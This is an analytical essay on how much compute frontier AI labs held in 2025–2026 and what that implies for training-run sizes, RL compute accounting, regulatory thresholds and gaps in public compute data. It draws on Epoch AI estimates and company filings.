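In September 2026, Epoch AI combined this evidence to estimate all the compute that each of five laboratories used at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving models. Its May estimates were more tentative and gave only rough figures for most of the five.

| Laboratory | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90 percent interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
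| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Disclosed power, spending |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips and how it divides them |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Leaked power figure, spending, known sites |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips and how it divides them |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Known data centers |

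The interval is narrowest for SpaceXAI and widest for the laboratories inside Google and Meta. Google had about four million H100-equivalents in operation, but it says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves both outside customers and companies that pay to use Gemini models. DeepMind shares the other half with services such as recommendations. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, including chips it had not yet installed. In mid-2025, outsiders estimated that Meta split its compute about evenly between frontier AI and recommendations. Later that year Meta gave frontier AI a higher priority and signed large cloud contracts, so the even split may already have been out of date.

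The estimate of Anthropic's power capacity relies partly on a figure of 1.4 gigawatts from an internal OpenAI memo. OpenAI competes with Anthropic and could have misjudged or understated Anthropic's capacity. Epoch AI also noted that Anthropic's cloud bill was only a little over 40 percent of OpenAI's, which seemed low for a company with about 70 percent of OpenAI's power.

Anthropic's compute cost $7.3 billion in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The growth rates in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* imply that about $4.4 billion of that was for the first nine months, which leaves $2.9 billion for the last quarter. If Anthropic had 1.19 million H100-equivalents throughout that quarter, it paid only about $1.10 per hour for each. It may have had fewer chips for most of the quarter, or its multi-year contracts for Amazon's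 and Google's own chips may have been cheap. If neither explains the low price, the true number of H100-equivalents is probably in the lower part of Epoch AI's interval.

The table leaves out chips that Microsoft and Amazon use to serve OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to their own cloud customers. Epoch AI thinks these would add roughly 25 percent to both OpenAI's and Anthropic's totals. These chips matter for measuring how much people use the models, but they hardly affect the limit on a training run, because OpenAI doesn't control the chips that Microsoft uses this way.

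### The largest run that the chips allow

The hardware formula turns the number of chips into a limit on training compute. Suppose OpenAI had used every chip it had at the end of 2025 for one run of 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds, at 35 percent of peak speed:

(1.74 × 10⁶) × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.35 × (7.78 × 10⁶) = 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP

This is about nine times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The same calculation gives 4.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Google DeepMind, 3.2 × 10²⁷ for Anthropic, 2.7 × 10²⁷ for Meta and 1.7 × 10²⁷ for SpaceXAI.

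OpenAI could never have done this in practice, because it would have had to shut down ChatGPT and stop all other research for three months. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly in 2025 between serving customers and research and development, which includes training. If a tenth of the research half went to the final runs that produced released models, the figure becomes

(4.7 × 10²⁷) × 0.5 × 0.1 ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

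The second figure is a twentieth of the first, entirely because of how OpenAI allocated its chips. Uncertainty about the number of chips matters much less, since Epoch AI's interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents would put the first figure between 3.4 × 10²⁷ and 5.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Even 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP isn't an estimate of OpenAI's largest run, because the one-tenth share is an annual average and a company can concentrate its training. If OpenAI put a whole year's compute for final runs into one model and trained it in 90 days, that run could reach 9.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and would occupy about 40 percent of the research chips during that time. OpenAI could also have divided the same compute among several models, each trained with well under 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

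The limit also depends on the date. In mid-2025, OpenAI probably had about 820,000 H100-equivalents, less than half its stock at the end of the year. An analyst who used the December figure for a model released that summer would set the limit at more than double its correct value. By December 2026, the 2025 figures were also badly out of date. Some outside forecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to reach 5 to 6 gigawatts by then, which Epoch AI interpreted as another year of roughly fourfold growth in compute. That growth would raise OpenAI's 90-day limit to about 1.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

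The chips in a training run constantly exchange results, which is easiest when they are close together, so the capacity of a single site can give a tighter upper limit on the run's compute. Project Rainier's 500,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, less than half the limit for all of Anthropic's chips. However, a developer can link several sites, so this tighter limit holds only if Anthropic trains at one.

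### The share that goes to final runs

The assumption that a tenth of research compute goes to final runs comes from Epoch AI's study of OpenAI's spending in 2024. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development that year. Epoch AI estimated that around $500 million of it paid for the final runs of released models, including GPT-4.5. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, basic research and unreleased models.

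In January 2026, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai went public in Hong Kong and had to disclose their compute spending. Both had published most of their models, so Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* could compare what they spent on research compute with what their released models should have cost to train.

| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share for final runs |
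|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6 percent |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3 percent |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6 percent |

Epoch AI estimated the cost of a run by reversing the hardware formula. It divided the model's estimated FLOP by the speed a chip achieves in practice, then multiplied the chip-hours by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. It assumed 15 to 35 percent utilization for pretraining and less for RL. Because a company pays for research some months before it releases a model, Epoch AI compared each period's spending with models released one quarter later.

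The Chinese companies' total spending is known reliably, but the cost of their final runs is uncertain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video generator, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 6.4 to 23.5 percent. Epoch AI's assumptions about RL are also uncertain. The article's main text uses a utilization of 5 to 20 percent, while the appendix uses 1 to 10 percent, and halving the utilization doubles the estimated cost.

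OpenAI's share is weaker still as evidence about the size of its models. Its calculation uses Epoch AI's guesses about GPT-4.5's cluster and training time, so an analyst who multiplied OpenAI's research budget by 9.6 percent to estimate its 2024 training runs would largely get those guesses back. The share is more useful for 2025, but only if OpenAI kept dividing its research budget the same way.

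Final runs also make up a larger share of operations than of spending, because they keep chips busier than experiments do. Researchers lose time during experiments to failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If final runs took 10 percent of the spending and achieved twice the utilization of everything else, they would account for 18 percent of the operations.

Companies behind the frontier might spend a larger share on final runs, because they can learn from their rivals which methods work. MiniMax fits this idea, and it may also have learned directly from other companies' models, since Anthropic accused it of training on more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. Z.ai doesn't fit, as its share is close to OpenAI's. With three companies and such wide errors, the evidence shows little more than that final runs take a minority of research spending. A tenth is a reasonable starting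 assumption for OpenAI, but the true share in a given year could easily be twice that.

### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the public in the United States has to publish a prospectus, called an S-1, that includes its accounts. Anthropic published its S-1 in October 2026 and amended it twice in November. Its shares began trading on November 19 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*).

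Outsiders could use the accounts to test earlier leaks. Epoch AI had estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, with $4.1 billion going to research and $2.7 billion to serving customers. The prospectus total of $7.3 billion is only 7 percent higher. Ed Zitron had also published what he said were Anthropic's bills from Amazon. They came to $2.66 billion for the first nine months of 2025, according to OSnews' *This is how much Anthropic and Cursor spend on Amazon Web Services*. That is about 60 percent of Anthropic's spending on compute in those months, a plausible share because the company was also a large customer of Google.

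Anthropic's IPO prospectus separates the cost of serving paying customers from the cost of other compute but gives no figure for training. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates the rest of the breakdown.

| Anthropic's compute costs | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
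| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude (estimate, at most) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use (estimate, at least) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

The last row combines spending on final training runs, experiments and Anthropic's own use of Claude, which is considerable because Claude writes most of the company's code. Anthropic told investors that it manages compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and did not disclose how it divides compute among them. If a tenth of the $5.93 billion went to final runs, it would have bought about 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP at $2 per H100-hour and 35 percent utilization. If all of it did, the compute would be ten times higher. Although the accounts remove much of the uncertainty about Anthropic's total spending, they remove almost none about its training runs.

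Spending is also hard to convert into a number of chips because Anthropic pays very different prices for similar computing. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on short-term contracts, which it said cost much more than its multi-year ones. Its total compute spending that quarter was nearly $10 billion, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At $2 per H100-hour, that would pay for about 2.2 million H100-equivalents. If the short-term computing cost $4 per H100-hour and the rest $2, the total would be about 1.7 million.

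SpaceX told investors in its prospectus that Anthropic had agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month for capacity at its two Colossus sites (quoted in Willison, 2026). The agreement covers all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. If the payment covered only Colossus 1, the price would be about $5.70 per H100-hour. The true price is lower because the payment also covers chips at Colossus 2, but it may still be well above $2. By the time of its own prospectus, Anthropic expected its payments to SpaceX to reach about $3.1 billion a month.

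Anthropic's commitments for future compute are far larger than its past spending. The first version of its prospectus left the total blank, but Tom's Hardware added up the named contracts and got about $782 billion to $807 billion. Anthropic gave a total of $895.4 billion on November 2. The total was $900.9 billion in the next amendment, eight days later, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

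These totals cover payments over many years, so they don't measure what Anthropic can train now. Of the total, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, and some payments run to 2045. According to *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*, a Reuters report in The Standard, about half of the November 2 total is due before the end of 2030. Anthropic must pay Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036 whether or not it uses the capacity, but either side can end the SpaceX agreement on 90 days' notice once its initial periods end in early 2027. Anthropic did not disclose how many chips or gigawatts the money would buy. At $2 per H100-hour, $70.7 billion would rent about four million H100-equivalents for a year, more than three times Anthropic's estimated stock at the end of 2025.

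### What the limits can settle

An upper limit is most useful for ruling out claims. A claim that OpenAI trained a model with 10²⁹ FLOP in 2025 would be false, because all the chips it had at the end of the year would together have needed more than five years to do it at 35 percent utilization. Even if the estimate of its chips were five times too low, the training would have taken more than a year. A claim of 10²⁷ FLOP for 2023 can also be ruled out, because OpenAI's whole stock at the end of that year would have needed about 325 days, and it had fewer chips for most of the year.

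For more ordinary claims, the evidence can change the probabilities without settling the question. Epoch AI's estimate of the cluster used to train GPT-4.5 ranged up to 100,000 H100s. OpenAI probably had about 200,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2024, so a 100,000-H100 cluster would have taken about half of its compute while it was also serving ChatGPT. A run on that scale was possible, but the lower part of the range looks more likely.

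The same figures can show whether a company could afford a run. At $2 per H100-hour and 35 percent utilization, 10²⁷ FLOP costs about $1.6 billion and 10²⁸ FLOP about $16 billion. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026. It could have paid for either run. Chips were the tighter limit, because the chips Anthropic had at the end of 2025 would have needed about 280 days to perform 10²⁸ FLOP, even if they had done nothing else.

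Having enough chips and money for a training run doesn't show that the run took place. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. An outsider looking only at Anthropic's contracts and data centers could not have noticed the delay. A company may also train a large model and never release it, and an outsider couldn't tell this from its chip count.

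Outsiders usually can't know that a training run happened unless the company says so. SpaceX stated in its May 2026 prospectus that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2. It was aiming for about 1.4 million H100-equivalents at the site, enough for 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. Willison's extract from the prospectus doesn't include the number of chips assigned to Grok 5 or the length of the run, so the model's training compute could be anywhere below that limit.

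## What a single compute figure leaves out

Even a published compute figure can be ambiguous. Producing a model takes several kinds of computation, and developers have no common rule for which to count. Two companies that did the same work could report totals that differ severalfold.

### The components of training compute

Every definition of training compute includes pretraining, and for years it made little difference whether a figure included anything else. Pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the European Union was drafting its AI Act, according to an article Epoch AI wrote with a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. The other components have grown since then.

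RL compute is harder to count because the model generates its own training data. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, and learning from that token takes another six, as in pretraining. If the developer discards three of every four attempts and trains on the rest, each token the model learns from requires 14 operations per active parameter, eight of them for generation. A developer that applied the pretraining formula only to the tokens it kept would report less than half of the compute.

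Scoring the attempts can take more computation. Developers often train a separate reward model for this, which may require generating and grading millions of answers. OpenAI's researchers credited a reward model and a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that other models also had a significant role in supervising the training of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September 2026 flagship. OpenAI has published no compute figure for either.

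Developers also train models on synthetic data, which is text written by other models. For phi-4, a small Microsoft model, generating this text with GPT-4o took about 25 percent of the pretraining compute budget, which Epoch AI calls a relatively extreme case. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, used models to write practice environments, including the tools, tasks and grading rules.

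A distilled model's compute total depends heavily on whether it includes training the larger "teacher" model. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the performance of its teacher, BERT, and took 3 percent of the compute, but a developer who didn't already have BERT would have to train both. Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth, whose training compute Epoch AI estimates at 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Counting all of that compute toward each smaller model would place them all above the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, however little compute their own training took.

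Epoch AI counts the compute used for pretraining and post-training (everything done to the model after pretraining, including RL). It leaves out synthetic data generation and other supporting work, as well as discarded runs and experiments. Those runs and experiments are probably the largest omission, since final runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024.

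What counts as part of the final run can be unclear. Suppose a developer discards the last week of a run, goes back to an earlier saved copy of the model, changes the data and continues. An estimate based on chip-hours would probably include the discarded week, while one based on parameters and tokens probably would not.

### Counting one base model several times

Suppose a developer pretrains a base model with 10²⁶ FLOP and builds three releases on it, each with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of RL. The training compute of each release is 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer used 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total, rather than the 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP obtained by adding the three figures, because it trained the base model only once.

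The per-model figure is the right one for comparing a release with a rival's model, because each release benefits from all of the pretraining. To estimate the chips, electricity or money used across releases that share a base model, the analyst has to count the base's pretraining only once. The figures also change if the developer starts each round of RL from the previous release instead of the base.

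| Method (figures in units of 10²⁶ FLOP) | Release 1 | Release 2 | Release 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate branches, base counted each time | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Three separate branches, base counted once | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| Each release continues from the last, all earlier training counted | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 4.8 |

The developer uses the same 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in every row. But between the first and third releases, training compute appears to grow by almost half in the last row and stay flat in the first row. Outsiders usually can't tell which row describes how a company worked.

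Epoch AI records fine-tuning compute separately from a model's total compute, which includes the training of its base model. Where both figures are available, an analyst can subtract the fine-tuning compute from the total to get the base model's compute, then count each base model only once. This only works if the analyst knows which releases share a base model.

SemiAnalysis claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base as GPT-4o. Epoch AI's imputed figure for GPT-4o is 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If SemiAnalysis is right, an analyst who counted that base separately for GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-5 would get 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining, four times what OpenAI used. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP is meant to leave out releases built on a model already listed, yet it has separate entries for GPT-4o, o1 and o3. Epoch AI could reasonably list them separately without confirmation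 from OpenAI, but the list may count one large pretraining run three times.

### How much of training is RL

Before reasoning models, developers typically used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for everything after it. The first reasoning models changed this ratio only modestly. Epoch AI guesses that reinforcement learning (RL) for o1 took less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, assuming GPT-4o was the base model. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, it estimates that RL used about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pretraining, or roughly 7 × 10²³ FLOP. During that RL training, the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 10 to 71 percent.

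Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reinforcement learning (RL) was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. If RL starts at a tenth of pretraining compute, one tenfold increase makes the two equal. The next would multiply total training compute by 5.5, so a developer can't continue at that pace for long.

xAI's Grok 4 is the best-known case of RL on a very large scale. In the announcement, xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the company says it used its cluster of 200,000 GPUs to run RL "at pretraining scale", with over ten times more compute than before. It gives no number of operations. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports that the tenfold comparison was with the RL for Grok 3. If RL for Grok 3 had taken 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase would bring it only to 10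 percent. It would have to start at 10 percent to draw level.

"Pretraining scale" could also mean that RL used as much chip time as pretraining, rather than as many FLOP. Chips do less useful arithmetic per hour in RL because they spend much of the time generating text. For MiniMax and Z.ai, Epoch AI assumed utilization of 15 to 35 percent in pretraining and 5 to 20 percent in RL. At those rates, equal chip time would make RL a third of the total FLOP in the middle of the ranges and 12.5 to 57 percent at the extremes. For a total of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, RL would account for about 6 × 10²⁵ to 2.9 × 10²⁶.

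Epoch AI's compute estimates for Grok-3 and Grok 4 are too uncertain for the difference between them to show how much compute Grok 4 used for RL. If Grok 4 reused a base trained with about as much compute as Grok-3, the difference would leave only 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for RL, but both estimates could easily be wrong by more than that.

Elon Musk's comparison at the launch is even less usable. According to R&D World, he said Grok 4 had received 100 times more training than Grok 2. Using Epoch AI's figure for Grok 2, that would be 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At 40 percent utilization, 200,000 H100s would need about 440 days to do that much computation, but xAI released Grok 4 five months after Grok 3. Musk described a tenfold increase from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and another from Grok 3 to Grok 4. He may have multiplied an increase in total compute by an increase in RL compute alone.

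Some evidence suggests that RL has since overtaken pretraining in compute for at least one product. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the marketing agency Digital Applied, says the software company Cursor disclosed that it used more compute on RL for its coding model Composer 1.5 than had gone into pretraining the base model. That doesn't establish RL's share of compute at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose pretraining runs may be far larger. In February 2026, Epoch AI still described the data on RL scaling as thin and thought RL had probably become more efficient since o1 and o3.

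### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

In September 2025, Epoch AI argued that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and the rise of RL is central to its argument. The claim covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's whole development, including experiments, probably took more compute than GPT-4.5's, because OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

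With the new RL techniques, from around September 2024, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, and it cost far less because so little was spent on post-training. Epoch AI illustrates this with a GPT-4.5 that took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new techniques, the same $2 million of post-training could give equal performance on only $20 million of pretraining, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million.

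These savings explain how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller run, but not why it didn't apply the same techniques to GPT-4.5 or give the smaller model enough RL to use up the larger budget. Epoch AI attributes this to a lack of time. Anthropic's models were ahead in coding, and many people had expected a GPT-5 since late 2023. Extending RL takes experiments and carefully prepared tasks, and a larger model slows both the experiments and the training. OpenAI may also have wanted a model that was cheap to serve, but Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, because OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a smaller one.

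Epoch AI had no direct figure for the compute used in GPT-5's base or its RL, but we can calculate how much RL would overturn the conclusion that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. If GPT-5 used GPT-4o's base, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, its RL would have needed about 3 to 11 times the compute of the base's pretraining to match the hardware estimate for GPT-4.5 of 1.4 × 10²⁶ to 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That much RL seems unlikely for mid-2025. But to match the lower figure for GPT-4.5 that Epoch AI imputed from benchmarks, 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, GPT-5 would have needed RL equal to only about 70 percent of pretraining. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on GPT-4.5 having used as much compute as the hardware evidence suggests.

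Another piece of evidence supports the larger compute estimate for GPT-4.5. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that the company needed more than one cluster to train the model and was "aiming for another 10x jump", in a discussion quoted in notes that also cite Interconnects. Ten times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well within the hardware range.

The counting rule could still reverse the comparison. Epoch AI raises the possibility that a developer might use a larger model to write training data for a smaller one. If OpenAI used GPT-4.5 to write training data for GPT-5, and the rule counted all of GPT-4.5's training compute toward GPT-5's total, GPT-5 would automatically have the larger figure.

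### GPT-6 and the meaning of version numbers

Epoch AI expected the fall to be temporary. Once RL made up a large part of training compute, further growth in RL would raise the total, and OpenAI was about to receive many more chips. So Epoch AI forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, unless a shortage of training data or RL tasks prevented it.

OpenAI's later statements support the forecast. Axios reports that GPT-6 Astra came from the company's largest training run, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called it the company's first run on that many GPUs. He declined to discuss the model's internal details when asked whether it had a new pretrained base.

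The type of chip is known too. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that OpenAI had trained Astra on about 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). The article's text describes these as server racks, but at 72 GPUs per rack that would be over seven million GPUs, far more than OpenAI had. Each GPU has about 2.5 times the 16-bit peak speed of an H100. At 35 percent utilization, 100,000 of them would perform 6.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days and would pass the top of the hardware range for GPT-4.5 after 63 days. OpenAI has not published the length of the run, so these figures only indicate scale.

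Astra's name is not evidence of its size. If GPT-5 used GPT-4o's base, a forecaster who expected it to continue the hundredfold jumps between earlier whole-number releases would have overestimated its pretraining compute by a factor of about 26. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5. If OpenAI had released it under that name, compute would have appeared to keep growing with each whole number, though more slowly.

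A smaller change in version number can also come with a larger change in the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* implies that GPT-5.5 had a fully new base and that GPT-5 through GPT-5.4 did not. Developers choose these names after most of the training is done, and they can consider performance, price or competition.

### Consequences for compute thresholds

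Laws that use a compute threshold are meant to identify the most capable models, but Epoch AI argues that reinforcement learning (RL) makes compute a less reliable indicator of capability. Its main example is o1, which used a small amount of additional RL compute and could think for longer before answering than GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, o1 scored 77 percent, compared with 48 percent for GPT-4o. Epoch AI thinks spending the same compute on more pretraining would have made almost no difference.

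If reinforcement learning (RL) can replace a roughly tenfold increase in pretraining compute, a model could stay below a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and still perform like one above it. For example, a developer could use 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining and a tenth of that for RL, for a total of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model might perform like an older kind of model pretrained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Because the savings vary by benchmark, it might match the older model in mathematics but not in general knowledge.

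Changing the threshold would not fix all of this. Legal definitions differ on whether to include synthetic data, and they may leave out teacher models and reward models. Users can also get much more from the same model with better tools. Claude Code, for example, makes Anthropic's models better at programming by giving them access to other software, without additional training.

Epoch AI doesn't conclude that governments should drop compute thresholds. Before training starts, a developer decides roughly how much compute to use, and an auditor can check the amount afterwards. The most capable models will probably still be among those trained with the most compute. A threshold can therefore serve as a first filter, followed by tests of the model's abilities. Epoch AI also suggests regulating particular uses of AI or whole companies. Regulating companies would avoid many counting problems, because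 regulators would not have to divide the compute for a shared base or teacher model among several models.

### Models that companies train but do not release

Lists of training compute mostly cover released models, so they can miss the largest model a company has trained. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 when OpenAI launched it in November 2022, but Brockman told Stratechery that GPT-4 had finished training around August. OpenAI released GPT-4 the following March. In the months between, the largest OpenAI model with a published compute figure was GPT-3, although the company already had GPT-4, which was trained with nearly 70 times as much compute.

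Such a delay matters more when training runs are growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, if every developer waited six months before releasing its models, the largest trained model would typically have used about 2.2 times as much compute as the largest released one. The delay also varies. For example, OpenAI held Astra back for more safety tests, while competition can push a company to release a model sooner.

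Some large models are more useful to their developer than to its customers. A company can use an expensive model to teach smaller ones or write their training data, and sell only the smaller ones. Meta's Behemoth is a rare publicly known example, and outsiders would have seen only the smaller models if Meta hadn't announced it. Epoch AI's list still describes Behemoth as in training and its compute figure as preliminary.

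Companies can also decide that a large model isn't worth selling. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 to customers but later "quietly retired" it, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. If OpenAI had made that decision a few months earlier, the public record would probably show GPT-4o followed by GPT-5, with no sign of the larger run between them.

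## How missing models distort the measured growth of compute

Most published estimates have frontier training compute growing by a factor of four to five each year. They all depend on models that have a compute figure, and since 2023 the largest models have often lacked one. Even a modest error in the growth rate matters for forecasts because it compounds. Over four years, compute grows by a factor of 625 if the annual factor is 5, but only about 150 if it is 3.5.

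### Published growth rates

The best-documented estimates come from a 2024 Epoch AI study, which used data from 2010 to May 2024. Epoch AI plotted the logarithm of each model's compute against its release date and fitted a straight line (a log-linear fit), whose slope gives the growth per year. It also tried lines with a bend or a jump, but kept them only where they fitted clearly better. To get 90 percent intervals, it resampled the models at random 1,000 times and repeated the fit each time.

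| Models in the fit | Period | Growth per year (90 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 times (3.7–4.6) |
| All notable models | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4 times (1.5–11.8) |
| Ten largest at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 times (4.9–5.7) |
| Ten largest, without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | After 2018 | 4.2 times (3.6–4.9) |
| Ten largest, with both AlphaGo systems | After 2018 | 3.3 times (2.8–4.1) |
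| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5 times (7.4–12.2) |
| Ten largest language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0 times (3.1–7.3) |

Training compute for language models as a whole grew so quickly because they started small and caught up with the largest game-playing and vision systems around 2020. The AlphaGo rows show how much a couple of unusual models can change the measured growth. Both systems were far above the trend in 2017, so including them makes growth look faster before that year and slower after it. The number of models counted as the frontier had much less effect. Epoch AI tried every cut-off from the single largest model to the top 20 and got fairly stable growth rates, and its later analysis found no significant difference between the top 5, 10 and 15.

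Epoch AI summarized the growth in training compute as four to five times a year and tested that range by extrapolating from GPT-3. The extrapolation predicted a largest run of 1 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP when OpenAI released GPT-4, and Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵. For the date Google announced Gemini Ultra, it predicted 4 × 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁵, and Epoch AI's estimate for that model was 5 × 10²⁵. Neither developer had published a figure, so the test compared the trend with two outside estimates.

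In its latest update, from November 2026, Epoch AI estimates that training compute for language models in the top five has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6. The data may be older than the update. Epoch AI describes the total increase since 2020 as roughly 10,000-fold, which takes about 5.7 years at that rate. Counting from January 2020, that period ends in autumn 2025, shortly after the release of Grok 4, the largest run with a public estimate. A later starting month could move the end into 2026, so this is only weak evidence.

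The main lower estimate comes from Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), which forecast growth of about 3.5 times a year, and possibly much less. The 3.5 figure is the product of growth in training spending, about 2.6 times a year, and growth in computation per dollar, about 1.35 times a year. The historical trend was faster partly because training runs had become longer, which can't continue indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of a growth rate of 4.8 times a year to longer runs. Without that third, growth would be about 2.8 times a year, but the same page also estimates that runs lengthened by about 1.4 times a year, which would leave growth of 3.4 times.

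Redwood's other argument relies on what outsiders could see in May 2025. Grok-3 was roughly on the old trend, but other companies did not seem to have released and kept in service any model trained with much more compute than GPT-4. Their training runs may have stopped growing, or they may have had larger models whose compute figures were not public.

### Why the gaps are not random

Missing compute figures distort the measured growth rate when the chance that a figure is missing changes over time or depends on the size of the training run. If figures were missing at random and at a constant rate, the measured frontier would be somewhat too low, since the largest model would sometimes be among the missing. But it would be too low by about the same factor every year, so the growth rate would hardly change.

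OpenAI published GPT-3's training compute but has withheld the figure for every flagship model since GPT-4. Developers are also most secretive about the models that probably used the most compute. The available data therefore seem to be missing models at the top of the distribution, and missing more of them in recent years than in early ones.

Epoch AI counted 70 notable base models from 2023, of which 44 had a figure for training compute. Since 2010, the number with a figure had grown by 18 percent a year and the total by 12 percent. If both trends continued, 61 of 88 models from 2025 and 140 of 155 from 2030 would have a figure, raising the share from 63 percent in 2023 to 90 percent in 2030. That rise is hard to believe because the number with a figure had fallen slightly since 2021. Epoch AI attributed most of the fall to delays in adding smaller models to its database, but also noted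 that frontier developers had been publishing fewer details.

Epoch AI's online explorer plots training compute only for models that have an estimate, so a reader can't tell from the chart that other models are missing.

### Costa's audit of 62 systems

Costa's audit, a single-author preprint with a cutoff of 12 August 2026, is the most detailed look at the pattern of missing figures. Costa set out to forecast AI capabilities from compute but found that the public data could not support such a forecast. He took compute figures mainly from Epoch AI and from Our World in Data, which republishes Epoch AI's series. For capability, he used the task horizon measured by METR, a research organization that tests AI systems. A model's task horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

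Of the 62 systems, 43 had a compute estimate. It was missing for 19 of the 27 closed models, including every closed model in the sample released in 2026, and present for all 35 open-weight models. The task horizons had the opposite pattern, with 26 closed models and no open ones. Costa's totals imply the following breakdown:

| | Compute and horizon | Compute only | Horizon only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
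| Closed models (27) | 7 | 1 | 19 | 0 |
| Open-weight models (35) | 0 | 35 | 0 | 0 |

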